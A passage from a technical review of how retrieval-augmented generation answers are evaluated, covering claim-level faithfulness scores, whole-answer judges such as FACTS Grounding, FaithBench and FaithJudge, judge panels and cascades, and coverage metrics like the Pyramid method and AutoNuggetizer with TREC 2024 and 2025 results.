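The method assumes that whether a fact has support is beyond dispute, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia to fit these assumptions, but the fit was imperfect. When they reviewed 30 of PerplexityAI's facts that had been labelled unsupported, they found that five were subjective, three were mislabelled and one came from a contradiction within Wikipedia. The assumptions probably hold less well for retrieved documents, which may come from many authors and dates.

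Ragas, by Es and colleagues, applies the same fraction to RAG, with the retrieved text in place of Wikipedia and a language model in place of the annotators. RAGChecker, by Ru and colleagues, also uses a reference answer, but its faithfulness score is still the share of the response's claims that the retrieved text supports. The reference affects only how the remaining claims are split between "self-knowledge" and "hallucination", so Answer C has a faithfulness of 0.5 regardless of the reference.

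Small differences in the judge's instructions can change what the fraction measures. In *HalluScan* (2026), the judge checks each claim against the context "and general knowledge". The stroke claim would pass that test, so Answer C would score 2/2 on the paper's faithfulness metric.

Another difficulty is deciding which statements need support. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) ran Ragas, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as its model, on 20 answers to questions that the supplied text only partly covered. Ragas scored every answer below 1, including the five that the author had judged free of unsupported claims. It counted advice, arithmetic on the supplied figures and "I don't have that information" as unsupported. The sample is tiny and only one person labelled it, but the problem follows from requiring the retrieved text to support every statement. That text rarely states what it leaves out, so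 a system can lose points for honestly reporting a gap.

### How finer splitting changes the score

Nothing in the formula fixes how small a claim should be. Answer B can score anywhere from 0 to 0.86 without a word of it changing:

| How the answer is split | Claims | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One claim: the whole answer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two: 18 mmHg over 12 weeks; eleven stopped because of dizziness | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
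| Three: 18 mmHg; 12 weeks; eleven stopped because of dizziness | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Five: pressure fell; it fell by 18 mmHg; 12 weeks; eleven stopped; the reason was dizziness | 5 | 4 | 0.80 |
| The same five, plus "some patients took the drug" and "the drug affects blood pressure" | 7 | 6 | 0.86 |

The last row adds two trivial claims that the answer implies and the passage supports. A system that pads its answers, for instance by restating the question, raises its score in the same way.

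Finer splitting can also lower a score. Suppose an answer adds the invented sentence "The drug reduced strokes by a third in older patients". That counts as one unsupported claim, or three if the splitter separates the strokes, the third and the older patients. Splitting a contradiction like the 18 mmHg produces some supported fragments, because it shares most of its content with the evidence. Finer splitting therefore tends to reduce the penalty for contradictions and increase it for invented additions, although a wrong dose may matter far more than a superfluous remark.

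Uneven splitting can change which answer scores higher. If the model divides the true half of Answer C into three claims (pressure fell, by 8 mmHg, against placebo), C scores 3/4, above B's 2/3. Anyone comparing two systems should at least use the same splitting model and prompt for both, and check whether one system's answers yield many more claims per sentence.

### Judging the whole answer at once

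Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding benchmark avoids the problem by not splitting responses into claims. Its first version has 1,719 tasks, half of them private, with source documents of up to 32,000 tokens, according to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). A judge reads the document, the request and the full response, and returns one verdict. According to *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), a single ungrounded claim fails the response, but statements that don't need grounding don't count against it. A response would therefore not fail for saying "I don't have that information".

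The first version used three judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each judge's score for a system is the percentage of the system's responses that the judge accepts, and the benchmark averages the three scores. Averaging was meant to reduce the effect of any preference a judge has for its own output, but it does not eliminate that effect. If each judge added six points to its own model's score, those three models would still have a two-point advantage over the others.

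Judges' bias towards their own responses may be a smaller problem than differences in how strict they are. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, three models judged one another's responses and their own, 511 from each model. None rated its own responses the most faithful. Gemini 2.0 Flash found slightly fewer unfaithful responses from o3-mini-high than from itself, o3-mini-high rated Gemini's responses above its own, and Llama 4 Maverick ranked its own last. But of Gemini's 511 responses, Gemini itself flagged 31 as unfaithful and Llama 4 Maverick flagged 71.

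The judges in FACTS Grounding also decide whether a response adequately addresses the request, and the benchmark disqualifies those that don't. This rules out evasive answers such as "The passage describes a trial of a drug", which is fully supported by the trial passage but useless to someone who asked what the trial found. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (December 2025) describes the second version, which keeps the overall method but changes the prompt, uses two newer judges, and counts such responses as inaccurate. Under FActScore, by contrast, a system could improve its average by declining the hard prompts. The FACTS rule doesn't measure coverage, though, so Answer A, which gives the main result but omits the dizziness, would probably pass.

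Whole-answer judges can also give graded ratings, but these can match human ratings on average while agreeing only moderately on individual answers. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate the groundedness of a student policy chatbot's answers from 0 to 2, using the same rubric as human raters. The average rating was 1.667 for the judge and 1.632 for the people, but the weighted kappa across individual answers was 0.40.

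### Does splitting make the verdicts more accurate?

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* also compares the two approaches, testing the same models on four sets of summaries with human labels. In the claim-by-claim condition, Llama 3.3 70B split the summaries into claims, which each model then judged with the Ragas prompt. In the other condition, each model judged the whole summary, using either the FACTS Grounding prompt or one that asks for reasoning first. The table gives the average balanced accuracy in percent.

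| Judge | Claim by claim | Whole summary, FACTS prompt | Whole summary, reasoning prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.0 | 76.6 | 77.4 |
| o3-mini-high | 72.1 | 75.0 | 76.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.3 | 74.4 | 73.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.8 | 67.4 | 75.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65.4 | 60.9 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.8 | 58.6 | 58.2 |

The four larger models did best on whole summaries. Splitting them raised Llama 3.1 8B's score by more than nine points but made no real difference to Qwen 2.5 7B once it had the reasoning prompt.

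This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting text into claims, because the prompts differ too. Trained checkers don't use a prompt, so their results show the effect more clearly, but those results are mixed. Four of the seven checkers were more accurate when judging claim by claim, with AlignScore-large rising from 58.3% to 65.2%. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, the most accurate of the seven, fell from 73.5% to 71.2%.

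One likely reason for the losses is that false alarms accumulate. The human labels apply to whole summaries, so a claim-by-claim method has to fail a summary if it rejects even one claim. A judge that wrongly rejects 3% of supported claims would fail 26% of faithful ten-claim summaries.

These results may not hold for current models, because the newest judge in the table dates from January 2025.

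Whatever it does for accuracy, splitting shows an editor which claim failed, and a single verdict on a long answer doesn't.

### FaithBench and its hard cases

One of the four test sets, *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), was much harder than the others. The researchers looked for summaries on which existing detectors disagreed, because they thought errors that any detector can find were a waste of people's time. They started with passages that ten language models had each summarized. Five detectors, including GPT-4o as a judge and Vectara's HHEM-2.1-Open, labelled the summaries. The researchers kept passages where the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. After they removed noisy passages, 660 summaries of 66 passages remained.

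Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in detecting such errors, marked suspect stretches of text with one of three labels:

- Unwanted: a clear error, such as the 18 mmHg in Answer B.
- Benign: unsupported, but true or sensible enough that a reader would accept it, such as the stroke remark in Answer C.
- Questionable: reasonable people could disagree about whether it is an error.

A summary gets its worst label, or "consistent" if it has none. A model's rank depends on which labels are counted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had unwanted errors in 49% of its summaries, the fourth-lowest rate of the ten models. Counting benign and questionable cases as well raised its rate to 84% and put it in a tie for seventh place.

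In a second round, after the annotators had discussed their differences, their agreement (alpha) was 0.75 for telling consistent summaries from unwanted ones and 0.58 when questionable cases formed a third category. In the first round, alpha was as low as 0 for some of the data.

The detectors performed close to chance, with balanced accuracy ranging from 44.9% for GPT-3.5-Turbo to 57.7% for GPT-4-Turbo. GPT-4o scored 56.3%, and three versions of MiniCheck scored between 50.5% and 55.0%. The selection process partly caused the low scores of the five detectors used to choose the summaries, because whenever they disagree, at least one must be wrong. GPT-4-Turbo and MiniCheck were not used in the selection and did little better, so the cases are hard for other detectors too. These figures don't estimate how well a detector performs on ordinary answers.

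Borderline cases also lowered the scores. The 2025 comparison used an expanded FaithBench but kept only summaries labelled unwanted or consistent, and GPT-4o scored 62.5% on these with much the same prompt. Splitting raised the scores of all seven trained checkers on this set, including AlignScore-large, which rose from 50.3% to 62.8%.

### FaithJudge: showing the judge other models' errors

FaithJudge, which Vectara's researchers introduced in 2025, uses the ten summaries that FaithBench has of every article. To assess one summary, the judge is also given the other nine, along with the words that annotators marked as wrong, the relevant part of the source and the label. It then gives a verdict on the whole summary.

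All the results in this table use o3-mini-high as the judge, and the figures are balanced accuracies in percent.

| Test set | FACTS Grounding prompt | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| FaithBench, unwanted and consistent summaries only | 68.8 | 84.0 |
| FaithBench, all summaries | 65.2 | 77.6 |
| RAGTruth, summaries | 80.3 | 84.9 |
| RAGTruth, question answering | 81.6 | 85.4 |
| RAGTruth, descriptions of businesses from data | 75.1 | 85.1 |

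On the first test, FaithJudge caught 322 of the 396 unwanted summaries and accepted 176 of the 203 consistent ones. The examples helped GPT-4o about as much, raising its score from 65.9% to 79.5%, but did not help Llama 3.1 8B.

Different models often get the same detail wrong, so seeing an error in one example summary can help the judge spot a similar error in another. A poster for *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* gives an example of a detail that is easy to miss. An article describes a chemical as "reportedly carcinogenic", but a summary by Grok 3 calls it "carcinogenic". FaithJudge flagged the omission of "reportedly".

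The examples also show how strict the annotators were. In FaithBench, the same two or three people labelled all ten summaries of a passage, so the judge's examples were labelled by the same people whose labels it has to predict. Some of the 15-point gain may therefore come from better imitation of those annotators, and the judge might agree less often with new ones.

FaithJudge needs human labels on several answers based on the same source. That suits a leaderboard, where every new model summarizes the same articles. An operator whose users ask new questions every day has no labelled answers for those questions.

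### Do several judges work better than one?

A panel helps if its members make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote would be right about 90% of the time. If they all fail on the same claims, the majority is right 80% of the time and costs three times as much as a single judge.

*Who judges the judges?* (2026) describes a 2024 panel of small models from different families that matched human judgements better than one large judge, at a seventh of the cost. In the FaithJudge tests, a majority vote of o3-mini-high, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick beat the best single member on three of four test sets, by 0.7 to 3.1 points, but lost by 1.6 points on the fourth. In another test, adding three weaker judges to o3-mini-high lowered its balanced accuracy on FaithBench from 84.0% to 80.2%.

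Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine leading models from seven families on three entailment datasets with 100 human labels per item. The nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones because they tended to be wrong on the same items. The panel's accuracy was 8 to 22 points lower than independent voting would have achieved, and the best single judge matched or beat the panel in every condition. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap. The judges assessed entailment pairs rather than RAG answers, but the task is nearly the same.

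Cheap decision models share many of these errors with larger models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined cases where Jev, TypeSafe's decision model, was confident and wrong. Between 96% and 97% of the language-model judges' verdicts on those cases repeated Jev's answer, so asking more judges would not have changed the result. The task was grading against a rubric, and some of the human labels may have been wrong, as Seo and colleagues found in other benchmarks.

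### Passing uncertain claims to a stronger model

A cascade sends every claim to a cheap checker and passes only the uncertain ones to an expensive model. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) simulated one with Jev and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims, 45 from each of the 11 datasets in LLM-AggreFact. Jev returns a probability *p* that the evidence supports the claim, and its confidence is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. The cascade keeps Jev's verdict if this confidence is above a threshold and otherwise uses Astra's.

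| Method | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims accepted | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 73.3% | 23.2% | $0.05 |
| Cascade, 30% of claims to Astra | 74.1% | 19.2% | $2.92 |
| Random 31% of claims to Astra | 73.4% | not reported | $2.81 |
| Astra alone | 73.8% | 14.1% | $8.93 |
| Only Jev's errors to Astra (impossible in practice) | 82.9% | 12.1% | $1.60 |

Jev and Astra have almost the same balanced accuracy, so almost any mixture of their verdicts does too. The cascade matches Astra's balanced accuracy for a third of the price, but so does sending claims to Astra at random. An operator who cared only about balanced accuracy could use Jev alone for a sixtieth of the cascade's price. With 495 claims, none of the accuracy differences between the three working systems is distinguishable from chance.

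More importantly, Astra accepted 28 of the 198 unsupported claims, while Jev accepted 46. Balanced accuracy hides this difference because Jev also accepted more of the supported claims. The cascade accepted more unsupported claims than Astra but fewer than Jev. In a RAG system that marks checked answers as verified, choosing either over Astra for the saving would mean marking more unsupported claims as verified.

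The last row of the table shows how much a cascade could gain if the cheap model, Jev, were reliably less confident on the claims it got wrong. Jev's confidence separates its right verdicts from its wrong ones with an AUC of only 0.72, although its probabilities separate supported from unsupported claims with an AUC of 0.87. Astra also can't correct every error, because both models were wrong on 66 claims, three times as many as expected if their errors were independent.

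When Do Rosario and Atef chose the cascade's threshold using the same claims they tested it on, the cascade looked better than it was, with balanced accuracy rising to 75.8% and the cost falling to $1.62. The figures in the table come from choosing the threshold on separate claims. Both researchers work for a company that sells claim verification, and they released their predictions and code.

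## How is coverage measured, and does it match human assessment?

Answer A about the blood-pressure trial passes every faithfulness check but leaves out the eleven patients who stopped taking the drug because of dizziness. Dejl, Barry and colleagues warn in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* that such omissions can do as much harm as false statements in sensitive fields. To measure omissions, an evaluator needs a list of what a good answer should contain and a way to decide which items an answer includes. People and language models can disagree about what belongs on the list and about which items an answer includes.

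### The Pyramid method

In *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (2004), Nenkova and Passonneau proposed basing the list on what several people independently chose to write. They collected human summaries of the same news articles and marked the "content units" in them, each a piece of information no longer than a clause. A unit's weight is the number of summaries that include it. For example, all four people who wrote summaries about the Lockerbie bombing mentioned that two Libyans had been accused, so that unit has a weight of 4. Three of them gave 1991 as the year of the indictment, so that unit has a weight of 3. The units form a pyramid when sorted by weight, with a few at the top that everyone included and many at the bottom that only one person included.

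A new summary's score is *P* = *D* / *Max*, where *D* is the total weight of the units it contains and *Max* is the highest total weight possible for a summary with the same number of units.

Suppose four people summarize the drug trial. All four mention the 8 mmHg reduction, three mention the dizziness, two mention the 12 weeks and one mentions the 412 adults. Answer C contains the reduction (weight 4) and the stroke remark (weight 0). The two highest weights are 4 and 3, so C scores 4/7, or 0.57. Answer A contains only the reduction but scores 4/4, because the formula compares it only with other one-unit summaries.

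That did not matter in the original study, where every summary had about 100 words. For answers of different lengths, dividing by the total weight of the pyramid makes more sense. The total here is 10, so A would score 0.4 and D, the copied passage, would score 1. *Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids for Manual Summary Evaluation* (2019) calls the Pyramid score essentially a measure of recall, which describes the version divided by total weight better than the 2004 formula.

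Nenkova and Passonneau also tested how many human summaries a pyramid needs. They ranked sets of five summaries using small pyramids and compared the results with rankings from pyramids built from nine human summaries. The average Spearman correlation was 0.41 with one human summary in the pyramid and 0.87 with four. One summary about an airline's financial crisis scored 0.76 against one pyramid of three, but averaged 0.46 over all pyramids of three. A coverage score based on a single reference answer therefore depends heavily on who wrote that answer.

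### Nuggets and the problem of length

A year earlier, Voorhees's *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* had described a method that needs one assessor per question and no human summaries. Eight systems answered 25 questions such as "Who is Colin Powell?". An assessor read the responses and listed the nuggets, which Voorhees defined as facts that the assessor could judge to be present in or absent from a response. The assessor marked a nugget as vital if a good definition had to include it. Systems received neither credit nor a penalty for including other nuggets.

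Recall is the share of vital nuggets that a response contains. Voorhees pointed out that recall can't be the whole score, because a system could get full marks by returning the entire document collection. Precision would require counting every fact in a response, which assessors had found unworkable in a trial. Voorhees used length as a rough substitute. Each nugget in a response, vital or not, gives it an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces. Precision is 1 if the response keeps within its allowance, and otherwise it is the allowance divided by the length. The final score combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

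*F* = (β² + 1)*PR* / (β²*P* + *R*)

Voorhees set β to 5 to give recall much more weight than precision, and acknowledged that the value was arbitrary. This setting makes the length penalty very mild. Suppose an answer contains all four nuggets about the drug trial but is 1,000 characters long. Its precision is 0.4 and its recall is 1, so it scores 0.95. With β set to 1, it would score 0.57.

The two best systems in the test averaged 936 and 1,121 characters per response, and the two worst averaged 85 and 34. But the system with the longest responses, averaging 1,237 characters, finished sixth. Across all eight systems, the Spearman correlation between length and score is about 0.55, which could easily be due to chance with so few systems. When Voorhees reduced the weight on recall, a system averaging 165 characters rose to first place and the one with the longest responses fell to last.

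Some later metrics instead penalize texts for containing too little. *RAPID* (2025), which describes a system for writing long articles, adds a measure called F1@300 to the FActScore of Min and colleagues. Its recall is the number of supported facts divided by 300, capped at 1. This prevents a system from scoring well with one safe sentence, but any 300 supported facts give full recall, however trivial they are.

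### How AutoNuggetizer works

Pradeep and colleagues automated Voorhees's method for RAG in a program called AutoNuggetizer, using GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. It scores an answer in five steps:

1. A language model grades how relevant each pooled document is to the question. The program keeps every document graded at least "related".
2. GPT-4o reads these documents in turn and updates a list of nuggets, which starts empty. Each nugget has 1 to 12 words, and the list can hold up to 30.
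3. GPT-4o labels each nugget "vital" if a good answer must contain it, or "okay" if it is worthwhile but not essential. The program keeps the 20 most important.
4. GPT-4o reads the answer and decides whether it gives full support, partial support or no support to each nugget. "Support" here means that the answer contains the nugget, not that evidence backs the answer.
5. The program computes the score.

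The main score is strict vital recall:

*V*(strict) = Σ *p*ᵢ / *N*(vital)

The sum covers only the vital nuggets, and *N*(vital) is the number of them. *p*ᵢ is 1 if the answer fully supports nugget *i* and 0 if it supports it partially or not at all.

In the drug-trial example, the 8 mmHg reduction and the eleven withdrawals because of dizziness are "vital", while the 412 adults and the 12 weeks are "okay".

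| Answer | Vital nuggets fully present | Strict vital recall | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the 8 mmHg reduction only | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| B: 18 mmHg, 12 weeks, dizziness | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| C: 8 mmHg, plus the stroke remark | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| D: the whole passage | 2 of 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Answer B shows why the score is strict. A judge might decide that "lowered systolic pressure by 18 mmHg" partly supports the nugget about 8 mmHg. If partial support counted as half, B would score 0.75, more than A, despite getting the trial's main result wrong.

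### Why neither score is enough alone

A, B and C have the same coverage, but their faithfulness ranges from 0.50 to 1.00. This is possible because strict vital recall counts only the vital nuggets in an answer, so false statements elsewhere in it don't lower the score. Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2024) state in *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* that their nugget scores do not account for hallucinations.

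Adding a sentence to an answer almost never lowers its coverage and may raise it, so a system that optimizes coverage alone should write as much as the rules allow. Faithfulness creates the opposite incentive. Suppose a model could make three claims, with 99%, 90% and 70% chances of being supported. Its expected faithfulness is 0.86 if it makes all three and 0.99 if it makes only the safest, even though the user may most need the riskiest one.

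Combining faithfulness and strict vital recall in a harmonic mean gives 0.67 for A, 0.57 for B and 0.50 for C, which is at least a defensible order. But D still gets a perfect 1, so an evaluation also needs a length limit or a penalty for irrelevant text.

### The TREC 2024 results

The largest test of AutoNuggetizer took place at TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, a series of contests for search systems run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its 2024 RAG Track used 301 questions from the logs of Microsoft's Bing search engine. The organizers chose questions that need several facts to answer, such as "why are cancer rates higher on the east coast". Teams could search the collection themselves or use 100 passages that the organizers had retrieved. Answers could be at most 400 words long, which limited how much a system could gain by padding. Citations were assessed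 separately.

NIST assessors judged 45 submitted systems on 56 of the questions. For 36 questions, they edited a list of nuggets that GPT-4o had drafted, which took about an hour per question. For the other 20, they wrote the list from scratch, which took about two and a half hours each. The assessor who had prepared a question's list then read every answer to that question and assigned the nuggets without seeing any model's labels.

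Pradeep and colleagues compared the human scores with those of the fully automatic procedure. When the 45 systems were ranked by strict vital recall, Kendall's tau between the human and automatic rankings was 0.887 for the questions with edited lists and 0.727 for those with handwritten lists. If there were no ties, the automatic ranking would reverse about 56 of the 990 pairs of systems in the first case and about 135 in the second.

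Having fewer questions explains part of the difference, because tau fell to 0.826 when the researchers used only 20 of the questions with edited lists. They suggest that GPT-4o's drafts may also have influenced the assessors who edited them. If so, 0.887 overstates how well the automatic procedure matches independent human judgement. The comparison can't show how large this effect was, because the two sets of questions were different.

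Agreement was much weaker on single answers. When Pradeep and colleagues pooled the scores for every combination of question and system, tau was between 0.297 and 0.438, depending on the kind of list and whether they counted all nuggets or only vital ones. Ranking the systems separately on each question and averaging the results gave a tau of 0.360 to 0.539. They conclude that the procedure is inadequate for diagnosing individual answers.

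Scores for single answers are also coarse. The edited lists averaged 14.1 nuggets, of which 61% were vital. With about nine vital nuggets per question, changing one label moves an answer's score by about 0.11.

Part of the disagreement on single answers came from the lists. When Pradeep and colleagues kept the edited lists and automated only the assignment, the average tau within questions rose from 0.490 to 0.662, and the pooled tau rose from 0.328 to 0.599. An evaluator with limited staff time could therefore have people prepare each list, which is needed only once, and have a model check every new answer against it.

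GPT-4o was stricter than the assessors. On the edited lists, it found full support for 27.2% of the nuggets it checked, while the assessors found it for 35.6%. Both found full support for 23.8%, so GPT-4o agreed with only about two-thirds of the assessors' full-support judgements. Some of its decisions look harsh. One answer about the slave trade mentions "gold, guns, and other goods from Europe" in describing what African rulers received. GPT-4o judged this only partial support for the nugget "African rulers exchanged slaves for firearms", so the answer got no credit for it.

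### The TREC 2025 results

The 2025 track replaced short questions with 105 "narratives", each a request of several sentences. One is about athletes' pay, inclusion, cultural influence, the business side of sport, and the effects of equipment, training and mindset. Language models split each narrative into "sub-narratives", such as "athlete compensation issues", and people reviewed the results.

Upadhyay and colleagues reported strict vital recall and a new score, sub-narrative coverage. Each nugget belongs to one sub-narrative, and an answer covers a sub-narrative if it fully supports at least one of its nuggets. In their worked example, an answer to the sports narrative fully supports one of three vital nuggets, so its strict vital recall is 0.33. It also fully supports a nugget not marked as vital. These two nuggets belong to different sub-narratives, so the answer covers two of the four,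 or 0.50. The new score shows whether an answer has neglected a whole part of the request, but it counts a topic as covered after a single supported fact, even though the topic may need many more.

Assessors assigned nuggets by hand to the answers of 20 systems on 22 narratives. GPT-4.1, which replaced GPT-4o for this step in 2025, assigned the same nuggets to the same answers. Upadhyay and colleagues also scored the systems with automatically generated nuggets, first from documents that people had judged relevant and then from documents that models had. The table gives the strict vital recall of four systems under each procedure.

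| System | Edited nuggets, assigned by people | Edited nuggets, assigned by GPT-4.1 | Automatic nuggets, relevance judged by people | Fully automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kun-Third | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| LAS-agentic-RAG-agent | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| combined | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| LAS-agentic-RAG-selector | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

All 20 systems scored higher when GPT-4.1 assigned the nuggets than when people did. The gap was 0.13 for LAS-agentic-RAG-agent and 0.09 for Kun-Third, and this difference reversed their order. LAS-agentic-RAG-selector scored 0.16 higher with GPT-4.1, which moved it from sixth place in the human ranking to third.

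The language model was stricter than the assessors in 2024 but more lenient in 2025. The model, the type of question and the method of generating nuggets had all changed between the two years, and no experiment separates their effects. An evaluator therefore can't correct automatic scores by adding or subtracting a fixed amount from an earlier test. A score of 0.50 from one procedure may also mean worse coverage than 0.39 from another.

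### Nuggets written as questions

The nuggets in AutoNuggetizer are short statements. *DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead writes them as questions with acceptable answers, which avoids duplicates. "The Statue of Liberty is 305 feet tall" and "The Statue of Liberty is 93 metres tall" might count as two nuggets on a list of statements. In the question format, they are two acceptable answers to one nugget, "How tall is the Statue of Liberty?" The format also suits collections in several languages, since the question can be in English while the evidence is in Chinese or Russian.

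To generate nuggets, a language model summarizes each retrieved document and writes up to six question-and-answer pairs from the summary. The program merges questions that mean the same thing and removes implausible answers. It rates each question on 19 criteria, such as clarity and relevance to the user's goal, mostly with a language model. A small classifier weighs these ratings to rank the questions, and the program keeps the top 20.

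Li and colleagues compared automatic and human-written nuggets using 59 systems that wrote reports on 16 topics for RAGTIME, another TREC track. The system rankings from the two sets of nuggets were correlated (tau = 0.734). In both cases, a language-model program, Auto-ARGUE, checked which nuggets each report contained. Any mistakes it made with both sets would affect both rankings, so the correlation shows only how well the automatic nuggets replace human ones.

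Comparisons with fully manual scores, for which people both wrote and assigned the nuggets, gave lower figures:

| Nuggets, all assigned by Auto-ARGUE | RAGTIME (2025) | NeuCLIR (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.578 | 0.630 |
| Generated by DoGMaTiQ | 0.505 | 0.586 |

NeuCLIR is an earlier TREC track on reports from foreign-language news. Replacing the human-written nuggets lowered tau by only 0.04 to 0.07. Agreement was already modest with the human-written nuggets, so most of the disagreement about system rankings seems to come from Auto-ARGUE's assignments.

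The results also depended on which model wrote the nuggets. When Llama 3.3 70B replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model used in the main version, the tau with human-written nuggets fell from 0.734 to 0.319. Ten of the 59 systems had also used Llama to write nuggets and build reports around them, and these received inflated scores. Li and colleagues attribute most of the drop to this circularity. A system can gain an unfair advantage if its developers and its evaluators use the same model to decide what a good answer should contain.

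### Subtopics, key facts and retrieved text

The list can also consist of broader topics. ICAT, a metric from Samarinas, Krubner and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Factual Accuracy*, splits an answer into claims, checks them against a knowledge source and measures how many expected subtopics the claims address. *Plan-and-Refine* (2025), which uses the metric, describes three versions:

- ICAT-M needs a list of subtopics for each question and human labels showing which documents address each one.
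- ICAT-S needs the list of subtopics, but a language model does the matching.
- ICAT-A has a language model write the subtopics as well.

The final score is an F-measure of factuality and coverage, so an answer that makes only one safe claim or lists many false ones doesn't score well. Samarinas and colleagues report a strong correlation with human judgements on questions from an older TREC track, each with up to seven subtopics.

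Subtopics take less work to produce than nuggets but are easier to satisfy. If the subtopics for the drug trial were "effect on blood pressure" and "side effects", the claim "Some patients had side effects" would cover the second without mentioning dizziness or withdrawals. *Beyond Precision* (2026) also objects to ICAT and similar methods because an open-ended question often doesn't specify all the relevant facts. For example, someone who asks what a trial found may not know to ask how many people dropped out.

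For summaries, Song, Su and colleagues (2024), in *FineSurE*, use "key facts", which are much like nuggets. A language model decides which sentences of a summary, if any, contain each key fact. This produces two scores:

Completeness = key facts found in the summary / all key facts

Conciseness = sentences that contain a key fact / all sentences

If the two vital nuggets are used as the key facts, completeness equals strict vital recall for the four answers about the trial. Answer D loses points for the first time on conciseness, because its first sentence gives only the number of adults and the length of the trial. D scores 2/3, while A scores 1.

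Song and colleagues compared several metrics with human completeness scores for 2,500 summaries from 25 older systems. The human scores came from people who had marked which key facts each summary contained.

| Metric | Correlation on single summaries (Pearson) | Correlation on systems (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| BERTScore | 0.455 | 0.619 |
| G-Eval (GPT-4's rating of the whole summary) | 0.314 | 0.908 |
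| FineSurE, key facts from GPT-4 | 0.571 | 0.905 |
| FineSurE, key facts from people | 0.688 | 0.949 |

The human scores and the last row use the same key facts, so the correlation of 0.688 measures only how well GPT-4 matches facts to summaries. When GPT-4 uses its own key facts, as it would have to for most operators, the correlation falls to 0.571.

High system-level agreement with human judgement doesn't show that a metric measures coverage. Song and colleagues used G-Eval's coherence rating, which isn't meant to measure completeness. On single summaries it did worse than counting shared words, but it ranked the systems about as well as FineSurE did with GPT-4's key facts. The better systems were probably better in most respects, so a metric could rank them correctly by measuring something else.

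Song and colleagues then used FineSurE to score summaries from eight language models. GPT-3.5-turbo scored highest on faithfulness, GPT-4-turbo on completeness and GPT-4o on conciseness. These models are old, but the result shows that the top-ranked model can depend on which score is used.

Context recall measures the share of the required facts that the retrieved text contains, whereas all the metrics above are computed from the answer. If the follow-up report that the retriever missed adds a third vital nugget, context recall over the vital nuggets is 2/3, and an answer based only on the retrieved text can score no higher.

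*CoverageBench* tests how much of the available relevant information the search results contain. Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026) note in the paper that the classic search metrics, precision and recall, reward a system for each additional relevant document. Ten articles that all report the 8 mmHg reduction would therefore score well on both, although nine of them add nothing to the coverage.

### Who decides what is vital, and what is missing?

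Changing one label can change which answer looks best. If an assessor labelled the withdrawals okay instead of vital, the 8 mmHg reduction would be the only vital nugget. The scores for A and C would rise from 0.50 to 1.00, and B's would fall to 0. A doctor who prescribes the drug would probably object to that label, but a researcher comparing the effects of several drugs might not.

Real labels can be just as debatable. For the question "Who is Christopher Reeve?", about the actor paralysed in a riding accident, Voorhees shows a list that labels his treatment vital but not his campaigning for people with spinal cord injuries. Language models tend to label more nuggets vital than people do. On the same TREC 2024 questions, assessors labelled about 60% of the nuggets on their lists vital, while GPT-4o labelled 66% to 70% of the nuggets on its own lists vital.

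Differences between assessors' lists can change systems' scores with little effect on their ranking. In Voorhees's test, two assessors made separate lists for each question. The best system scored 0.688 with one set of lists and 0.757 with the other, but the two rankings of the eight systems differed only in the order of two systems with almost equal scores.

The score also depends on how finely the assessor divides the facts. Splitting the dizziness nugget into "eleven patients stopped taking the drug" and "the reason was dizziness" would lower A's score to 1/3 and raise B's to 2/3. Content units were later defined as units that need no further splitting, but *QAPyramid* (2024) points out that this definition is still ambiguous. It proposes using questions and answers about each sentence to make the division more consistent.

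The Pyramid method counts how many writers include a fact, so it doesn't rely on one person's opinion. Automatic systems can instead count how many documents mention the fact, but this may not measure its importance. When Li and colleagues kept the 20 nuggets that appeared most often in the retrieved documents, the tau with human-written nuggets was 0.541, compared with 0.591 for 20 chosen at random. News articles often repeat the same background, and the fact a particular user needs may appear in only one of them. *Beyond Precision* weights each fact by its relevance and salience. Someone still has to set these weights, but they allow finer distinctions than "vital" and "okay".

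Even a careful list will be incomplete. In the Pyramid study, four summaries of about 100 words contained 34 to 40 different content units, and ten summaries contained about 60. AutoNuggetizer keeps at most 20 nuggets. If its list omits the follow-up report's finding that blood pressure returned to its old level, an answer gets no credit for mentioning it. Under a 400-word limit, including the finding could lower the score by displacing a listed nugget.

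## How is it checked that cited passages support the sentences citing them?

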